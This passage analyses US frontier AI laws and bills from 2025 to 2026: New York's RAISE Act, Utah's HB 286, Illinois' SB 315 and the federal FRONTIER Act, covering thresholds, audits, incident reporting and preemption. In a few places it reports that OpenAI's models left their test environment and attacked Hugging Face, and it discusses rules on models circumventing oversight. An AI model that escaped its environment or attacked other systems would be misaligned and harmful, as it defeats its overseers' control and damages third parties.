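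The plan drops the protection for companies' methods that made agreement with Ball possible. Kapoor and Narayanan would have reasons both to support it and to object. Spreading algorithms among many companies would answer their complaint that strict control of AI concentrates power. But the plan restricts research in anticipation of harm, which is one of the features they use to define an "extraordinary" intervention. It also depends on controlling the supply of chips, whereas they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. If they are right that training will keep getting cheaper, a cheater could eventually train models on chips outside the agreement, and the published algorithms would make that easier.

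## Disclosure bills in New York, Utah and Illinois

Kokotajlo asked for more disclosure with each proposal, while state legislators mostly settled for the requirements California had already passed in SB 53. New York's governor weakened a stricter bill to roughly match SB 53. A Utah Republican adapted SB 53 for his state, but the White House opposed the bill. Illinois went further and required the independent audits that California's legislature had dropped after industry objected.

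### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047 inspired the bill. Like SB 1047, the June text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", giving the state more power over releases than SB 53 does. It would have given the public less information than SB 53 because it did not require a public report with each release, and it also lacked SB 53's whistleblower protections.

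New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. No law obliges legislators to pass them, though no legislature has broken such an agreement, and Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one bill in seven this way (MultiState, 2025). She proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act. City & State (2025) reported that she treated the rewrite as her best offer and that legislators could not accept so much weakening, so the talks seemed to have stalled. Legislative leaders then won back some of the bill's strength. Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed the promised amendments on March 27, 2026.

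Hochul gave her reasons in a memorandum, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Ball had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. But vagueness doesn't explain why the amendments cut the penalties by nine-tenths, because a smaller fine doesn't make a duty clearer. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. That explanation fits the smaller penalties better. Public accounts do not establish which companies asked for which cuts.

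Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describe the main changes and the remaining differences from California:

| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those spending at least $100 million on compute | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
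| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, so legislators appear to have won the higher figure for repeat violations. They also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. But New York's deadline runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred, while California's runs from its discovery. A company that spent three weeks deciding whether a strange event qualified could argue that its 72 hours in New York had not yet started.

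The June text based coverage on a spending test, somewhat like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could have owed the full set of duties as soon as it trained a large enough model. After Hochul changed the test, a company with no revenue falls outside the top tier in New York, as it does in California.

The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to administer the act. Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept a federal rule as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as California's can. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) concludes that the amended law closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

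These accounts trace the RAISE Act to SB 1047 and then to SB 53, and none mentions a joint proposal. When the legislature voted in June 2025, the only joint proposal in print was Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed. The bill had little in common with it, leaving out the op-ed's whistleblower protection and including the kind of limit on releases that the op-ed had avoided.

### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), in January 2026. Its thresholds were almost exactly those of California's SB 53. A large developer would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan, with nearly the same required contents as in California, and publish summaries of its risk assessments before releasing a new model. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first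 violation and $3 million for each later one.

Fiefia's main addition would have required a large developer to publish and follow a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. It would also have given the developer 15 days to report any case in which the chatbot treated a minor in a way that, if a person had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Ball's draft federal statute had a comparable annex on minors. Fiefia told legislators about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose family is suing OpenAI.

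HB 286 also restored some of what California had cut. It required developers to report theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. The second requirement would have removed one of the doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Every employee could report a danger to the state, while SB 53's special protection covers only staff who work on safety incidents. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, but the employer could recover its legal fees if the suit had no reasonable basis.

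The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia told the committee he had already removed a mandatory outside audit from the bill. TechNet, a trade association that had also opposed SB 53, said the bill still went well beyond California and New York and sped up the timelines. The child protection plan does go beyond those states' laws, but the claim about timelines is wrong for the text the committee approved that day, which has the same deadlines as California's law.

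Deregulation-minded analysts were divided. Kevin Frazier, who had criticized SB 1047 on the Lawfare podcast and was now also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News (2026) that Fiefia's bills rested on "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users, and that they might violate the First Amendment. The Libertas Institute, a free-market group in Utah, objected in a statement copied on WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) that terms such as "severe emotional distress" were too vague for million-dollar penalties, so companies would restrict what minors could do. This criticism of the child provisions is fair, but it hardly applies to the public safety plan, in which each company sets its own thresholds. A vice president of the Heartland Institute, also a free-market group, defended the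 bill in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) as a measured bill that creates no new agency and leaves technical design to the companies.

### The White House letter

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memorandum, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It gave no further reason. A source told Axios that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had told him that no change would satisfy them.

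Other explanations came secondhand. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz was more specific, telling reporters that he could understand the administration's worry about a state "telling the federal government" what to do on national security (Cabrera, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026). The bill's text gives this worry little support, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and lets companies make any redactions that national security requires.

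The administration's general objection was to the number of state laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 said that excessive state regulation kept American companies from innovating, and his AI adviser David Sacks warned of fifty different sets of rules. This is a weak objection to HB 286. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a critical account in Model Republic, points out that Sacks had praised Hochul for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, the law on which Fiefia had modeled his bill. Trump's order had also exempted child safety from the state laws it wanted Congress to displace. The argument is more coherent if the administration wanted no state disclosure laws at all, since several attorneys general would still be interpreting even identical laws.

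In reply, Fiefia thanked the White House for its engagement and said he hoped to find common ground, but he maintained that "transparency, accountability, and clear guardrails" had to be the basis of any responsible AI policy. He told KUER that he saw the memo as a step toward "future partnership and dialogue". Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, accepted a federal interest in competition with China but said he would get involved once companies sold sexualized chatbots to children in his state.

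The legislative history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill never reached the Senate, though some later accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), say it died there. House members "circled" the bill on February 5, holding it on the calendar without a vote. It went back to the Rules Committee on March 3, and the House filed it among its failed bills three days later.

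The bill had therefore stalled a week before the memo, though at about the time that officials began calling Fiefia. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom it" (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). She is probably right that the memo ended any chance of a House vote, but it is less clear that the Senate would have passed the bill. Cullimore had said in January that HB 286 might influence how companies build future models, where he wanted a very light touch, and that it could conflict with Trump's order. According to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate.

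Neither HB 286 nor its announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, cites a joint proposal. The announcement credits AI experts and child safety groups. The bill's link to California is better documented, since the Secure AI Project and Encode, which had sponsored California's SB 53, both endorsed it in the announcement. They also paid for a poll that found about 90 percent of Utah voters supported the bill, so that figure should be treated with some caution.

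### Illinois' SB 315 and its audits

Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to AnIntent (2026), a blog that credits NBC News for the figures. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack could not have prompted the law. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the act is modeled on the California and New York laws. The attorney general enforces it, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

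The Illinois act adds a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The whistleblower rules and some reporting duties begin on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. The act also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of results (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

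An audit can check whether a company follows its published framework, which published documents alone cannot show. Suppose a framework promises that a separate team will review each model before staff use it widely. Under SB 53, anyone can read the promise, and skipping the review breaks the law, but only people inside the company would know that it had happened. An auditor can ask to see the record of the review. Model Republic claims that Google and OpenAI have already failed to follow the plans that SB 53 makes binding. California does not require anyone with access to the companies' records to settle such claims, but Illinois will from 2028.

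As Transformer noted, the audits test whether a company follows its own framework, not whether that framework is adequate against catastrophic risk. If the company in the example had promised only to "consider" a review, an auditor could report full compliance without learning whether the model was safe. Akerman, a law firm, compares the act loosely to securities law, under which a company must tell the truth about itself and the public decides what to make of it. SB 315 requires much less of auditors than the joint statement by Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's groups proposed. It is closer to California's July 2025 draft, but its audits start two years sooner.

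OpenAI endorsed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though it had not endorsed SB 53 the year before. It already had to publish a framework for California, so little in SB 315 apart from the audit would have been new to it. It may also have wanted similar state laws to become a national standard. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against the bill, so the state's Republicans evidently did not see the audits as a reason to oppose it.

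None of the deregulation-minded analysts who took part in the earlier disputes seems to have endorsed or attacked SB 315 in print. The act has private firms do the checking, as Ball had told Kokotajlo he preferred, but that is not evidence that he supported or influenced it. The lawyers and reporters who describe the act's origins name the California and New York laws, and none of them cites a joint proposal.

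The Illinois act also sharpened the disagreement about state laws in general. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers see the three laws as essentially a national framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as adding to an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that operates nationwide will tend to meet the strictest version of each rule, which in practice means New York's deadline and Illinois's audit. Safety advocates can welcome this as states raising the standard for one another, but the same process made Ball want a three-year pause.

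Utah may also require audits. Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the June 2026 primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and at a panel in Washington on December 1 he said that he would bring his bill back in the next session. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering whether to require the audits he had removed, and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, responded that legislators must first define what an audit measures and against which standard. Illinois uses each company's own framework as the standard, which is easy to apply but allows two companies to pass after promising very different things. Schruers suggested using established bodies such as the International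 Organization for Standardization, whose standards, once they exist, would make audit results comparable.

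## Congress from the 2025 moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

State disclosure laws spread in 2026 partly because Congress had failed to stop them. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, with almost no federal rules in exchange. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who supported that attempt, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their bill would make large developers publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on those subjects.

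### The moratorium and the whistleblower bill

The moratorium was a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the Republican budget package of 2025. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have displaced every state AI law except generally applicable ones and put essentially nothing in their place. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have enforced a law written for AI companies, even one that only required them to publish their safety plans.

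Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A week later, Senator Wiener published the amendments that turned California's SB 53 into a disclosure law, which the moratorium would have made unenforceable until 2035. The senators were rejecting a ban with no replacement, so the vote does not show that 99 of them wanted disclosure rules.

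Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal counterpart of the fourth measure in Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed. It would protect employees of AI companies who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 gives that protection only to staff who handle safety incidents, and only for catastrophic risks. Bullock calls Grassley's bill the gold standard for federal AI whistleblower law, because legal work on frontier AI could plausibly create dangers the government ought to know about. The bill had a conservative sponsor and the support of whistleblower organizations, but Congress had not passed it when Bullock wrote in July 2026.

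### What the White House did without Congress

After the Senate vote, the administration looked for ways to restrain the states without a new law. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal broadband program. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

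The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped weaken the law without a ruling in the administration's favor.

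In June 2026 the administration changed direction. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April, and senior officials began to talk about the dangers of frontier models as well as the burden of regulation. Trump then signed an order creating a voluntary program in which the government would test frontier models and get early access to those with advanced hacking skills. According to Transformer, Ball wrote that he was surprised by this "fairly major win for the safety contingent" within the administration, which he saw as a loss for the faction around Trump's adviser David Sacks. He also feared that the order would lead to licensing and complained about its secrecy. Both objections are consistent with his earlier proposals, which asked companies to inform the public, whereas a classified program would inform only officials.

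Within days, federal control of model releases came by a different route. On June 12 the administration used its export control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials improvised it from powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The episode weakened the argument for Congress doing nothing, since companies now faced federal regulation even without a statute.

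### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, eight days before the Fable decision. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in a Bloomberg Law op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy can last only "if it's written by both parties". The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as AI lessons in schools and labor market data.

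Bullock found that the drafters had copied some of the transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53, and the text supports this. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires the report on each new model to contain the same six basic facts as SB 53, including a means of contact and any general restrictions on use. The draft also copies California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. Its revenue threshold, which Mollenkamp reports as $500 million a year, matches California's too. SB 53 is the only text whose influence on the federal bill is well documented.

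The draft went beyond SB 53 by letting the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for frameworks and reports, and by requiring large developers to hire independent verification organizations, private firms that the federal center CAISI would license. Every six months, these firms would check whether a company followed its framework, as auditors in Illinois will do every year, and also whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risk. CAISI would have received $100 million a year to run the system.

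In return, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The transparency duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies had a year to publish their first frameworks, so the federal duty to have one would have lasted only two years. Ball's draft statute was more favorable to AI safety advocates because its disclosure duties were permanent and only its bar on state laws expired.

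### The case for a federal law

Bullock's main argument for the bill is that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, perhaps within two, only the federal government will have the expertise and legal authority to deal with it. An agency cannot build that expertise in a few months, so Bullock thinks Congress should start now, even with modest duties. Anton Leicht made a similar case.

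Bullock also thinks federal rules could make existing disclosure duties work better. He cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but a federal agency could do so by setting minimum standards. He also worries that because AI companies in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to give them the least trouble. Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence" but does not empower any agency to write detailed rules. A federal licensing agency could remove auditors who approve everything.

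This argument depends on who runs the agency. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown skepticism about AI safety, but replies that the legal powers would still be useful if a later event changed officials' minds. That is plausible, but a skeptical secretary could write weak rules while the statute kept states from writing stronger ones.

### Objections to the June draft

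The sponsors presented the preemption clause as narrow, saying it would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would also displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of the state's law on watermarking. Bullock expected it to reach much further, because courts often consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

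The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. If a state requires a chatbot's operator to prevent sexual conversations with minors, and the operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court could find that the law regulates development, even though on its face it regulates deployment. Bullock listed Idaho's chatbot law among those at risk. He judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good, because broad preemption might fix a 2026 compromise in place while models became more dangerous.

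AI safety groups opposed the draft for similar reasons. Mollenkamp reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and that his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to reject it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. The June draft met that test for audits, which only Illinois required, but failed it for child safety and training data, where it displaced or threatened state rules without replacing them.

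On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, also objected in a signed letter, predicting that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. Her complaint is fair for those subjects but not for frontier safety. Another motive for House Democrats to oppose the bill was to deny Republicans a victory before the midterms. House Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical as well.

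Bullock proposed a compromise he called one-to-one preemption. Congress would displace state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors could show that their clause did only this. He also asked for real whistleblower protection and a clear way to penalize companies that ignored their auditors.

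### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with the same four colleagues. They left out the June draft's sections on schools and the workforce and rewrote much of the rest. The table compares the bill with that draft and the two most similar measures.

| | SB 53 (2025) | Ball's draft statute (2025) | Great American AI Act (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
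|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with a 10^26-operation model and over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that spent $1 billion on frontier research in 36 months | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with a 10^26-operation model that spent $1 billion on AI and took in over $50 million in 36 months |
| Incident reports | 15 days | Whatever the company's framework promises | 15 days | 72 hours |
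| Outside checks | None | None | Licensed auditors, twice a year | Yearly audit; licensed assessors for the largest companies |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who handle safety incidents | None | Staff who report a violation of federal law | None |
| State laws displaced | Not applicable | Four subjects, for three years | Laws on model development, for three years | Three frontier safety subjects, with no end date |

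The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three tiers of developers. Every company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report incidents. A "large" developer, which also meets the spending and revenue tests in the table, must publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. A "very large" developer, which spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue over the same 36 months, must also hire a licensed assessor.

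The spending test covers some companies that California's top tier misses. A firm that spends $400 million a year on AI and earns $20 million would reach $1.2 billion in spending and $60 million in revenue after three years. It would need a federal framework if it had trained a large enough model, though its revenue is far below California's threshold. But a company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, would be exempt from the framework and audit duties because it has no revenue. Ball had designed his own spending test to include that company.

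A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise any of the thresholds but could not lower them. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that better methods would let companies build powerful models with less computing power. If they were right, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold.

### Incidents and disclosure

The incident rules are stricter than California's. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model are reportable even if nobody is hurt, as in the summer 2025 draft of SB 53. The 72 hours begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so, unlike in New York, it could not gain time by deliberating.

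This bill would probably have required a report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face earlier that month. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the models left their test environment and attacked another company, which fits the ordinary meaning of the term. The Under Secretary could ask for more detail than California's short form requires, and could order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its finding, so the attack is unlikely to explain these provisions.

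SB 53 and the June draft both required a company's framework to explain how it manages the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. California's attorney general could use that requirement in SB 53 against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act weakened disclosure by dropping the requirement, although a framework must still explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, and large developers must send the government summaries of the risks every three months.

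The federal bill would also do little to advance Ball and Kokotajlo's first measure, public notice of a major new capability. It would let a company postpone its public report on a model that it gives to outsiders confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary. Under this exception, Anthropic might have kept its report on Claude Mythos Preview from the public when it released the model to selected partners in April, whereas SB 53 required it to publish at that point. The bill would not require model specs either.

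### Audits and licensed assessors

An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted records and staff, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The government does not license these auditors, so Bullock's worry about Illinois still applies to companies in the middle tier. The June draft would have required licensed auditors for every frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue, including any in the middle tier here.

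Very large developers would face a harder test, in which a licensed assessor would judge at least every six months whether their safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. This standard permits more danger from more useful models. It also requires the assessor to compare the probability of a mass casualty event with economic benefits that nobody can measure well.

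An assessor that finds a deficiency must recommend corrections. The company has 14 days to describe how it has responded or will respond, and the assessor has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The assessor can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This gives it a reason to report problems. But the bill also shields assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

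In June, a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do whatever the assessor considered necessary. The July text penalizes a company for failing to respond to the assessor or misrepresenting its response, but does not clearly require it to make the corrections. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrections are mandatory. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that is 30 days late with a required document could owe $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

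### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act goes well beyond disclosure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to about 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on fresh findings. The company could demand a hearing and, after a final order, go to federal court in Washington. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

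California dropped SB 1047's limits on releasing dangerous models when it passed SB 53. Obernolte had supported a moratorium on state AI laws, but a year later he sponsored legislation that would let the federal government halt a model even before its release. The Fable decision is a likely reason for including this power, since it does not appear in Bullock's summary of the June draft's risk provisions and the sponsors added it within six weeks of the decision.

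The provision would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did with Fable 5. A company could therefore prefer the provision to the existing situation, in which it does not know which law the government will use or how to get a restriction lifted. OpenAI's policy blueprint in June asked for mandatory federal testing of the most capable models, but without any power to block a release.

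### The new bar on state laws

The July bill adopts Bullock's one-to-one principle for the scope of preemption. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over government purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets. States would keep a role in enforcement, since attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue to collect federal penalties.

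However, the sponsors removed the June draft's three-year limit, so under the July bill states could not write frontier disclosure rules again unless Congress changed the law. At a panel in December, Fiefia still criticized the federal bill for a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith. His criticism fits the June draft and would be stronger against the July text. The lack of an end date also gives Bullock more reason to fear that the law would fix a 2026 compromise in place.

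The bill also has a gap at the start. It sets no separate date for the bar on state rules, so the bar would apply on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. In the meantime, neither California nor any federal official could make a company follow its own framework. Ball's draft had the same gap for 180 days.

### How much the bill owes to Ball

Two of the July changes moved the bill toward Ball's draft. The spending threshold is the same, $1 billion over 36 months. The preemption clause has the same structure, with a ban on new substantive obligations for developers in listed subjects, followed by exceptions for general laws and for rules about use. Both texts also leave out whistleblower protection. These similarities suggest that the drafters knew Ball's text or a common source, but this is unconfirmed, since neither the bill nor the sponsors'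 summary mentions him.

The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors resemble the private governance bodies in his earlier plan, but the Act shields the assessors from lawsuits, while his plan would have shielded the developers. Proposals for licensed private evaluators were common by 2026, so this similarity is weaker evidence than the threshold and the preemption clause.

The July bill did less on Bullock's other two requests. It dropped the June draft's whistleblower section, which he had considered nearly useless, without replacing it. State whistleblower laws would survive because the bar does not cover them. The bill only partly met his request for a way to enforce assessors' findings, through the emergency power and whatever rules the Under Secretary writes.

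### Industry and the free-market side

On July 28, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, was not among them. CCIA wants a single national standard and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his growth assumptions. The estimate is also hard to apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws alone.

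Others on that side had come to accept that preemption would require concessions. Jung (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, wrote in June in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Leicht and Ball had argued this in 2025, when many supporters of preemption thought they could get it without compromising.

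### Trahan's outline and the midterms

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn the bar on state rules into floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal bill survive and weaker ones are overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The 2025 joint essay by Kokotajlo, Narayanan and others had called for public information about that kind of research, though no published account reports that it influenced her.

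A federal floor would probably satisfy most of the safety groups that fought the June draft, because states could keep strengthening their laws. It would give industry much less, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the December panel that the real question is whether companies get a harmonized national approach.

Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. California's 15-day reporting deadline is clearly weaker than a 72-hour one. But a state might require reports within 24 hours only for incidents that injure someone, a rule that is faster but covers fewer incidents. Judges could compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, and a company would not know in advance which state rules still applied. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, suggested on the same panel that Congress match the strongest state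 protections and let courts resolve only direct conflicts. Differences between states would then be less of a concern for companies, but they would first have to accept the strictest rules.

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act has not visibly advanced since the House sent it to two committees in July. It will expire with the old Congress, and someone would have to reintroduce it in the new one. A Democratic bill that set a federal minimum and left stricter state rules in place could pass the House without Republican votes. In the Senate it would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who has asked for one federal standard, would have reason to veto it.

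None of the three panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety, but incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI, which would have taken some of their jurisdiction. Democrats won full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, a Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress, and the July bill does much the same. He still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah because Congress has not acted.
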